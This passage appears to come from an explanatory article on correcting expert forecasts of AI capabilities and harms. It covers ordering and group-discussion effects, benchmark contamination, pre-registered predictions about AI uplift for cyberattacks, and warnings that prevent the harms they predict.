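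An upward correction could also add to an existing upward bias. The experts saw the tasks in order of increasing difficulty, and some said afterwards that this order had inclined them to raise their estimate each time. The group was also small, with only seven experts answering every question. Murray and colleagues excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

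Discussion changed some answers substantially. One expert lowered their estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30%. A correction learned from forecasts people made alone may therefore not suit estimates they revised in a group.

Experts can also err in one direction about tests and in the other about harm, as they apparently did for the virology test and the later laboratory trial.

One possible reason is that scores can rise more than useful ability does. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options in MMLU questions 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen some of the test during training. If such exposure inflates a score, forecasters who underestimate that score may not have underestimated how much AI can help a criminal.

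To correct estimates of harm, analysts need to know how far off earlier estimates of harm itself were. Murray and colleagues hope to find some of these errors by publishing predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. They also suggest comparing their models with data from security companies. One of their models predicts that ransomware groups will carry out noticeably more attacks once AI can solve all the tasks in BountyBench, a test based on real software vulnerabilities. Such a rise will be hard to attribute to AI of a particular ability, because AI keeps improving while the data come in.

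Forecasts of harm can also change the outcome. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts about AI influence funding and regulation, and warnings about cyberattacks may similarly lead companies to improve their defenses. If a warning prevents the attacks it predicted, the expert's error will be negative. An analyst who lowers the expert's next estimate because of that error will mistake a useful warning for bias.
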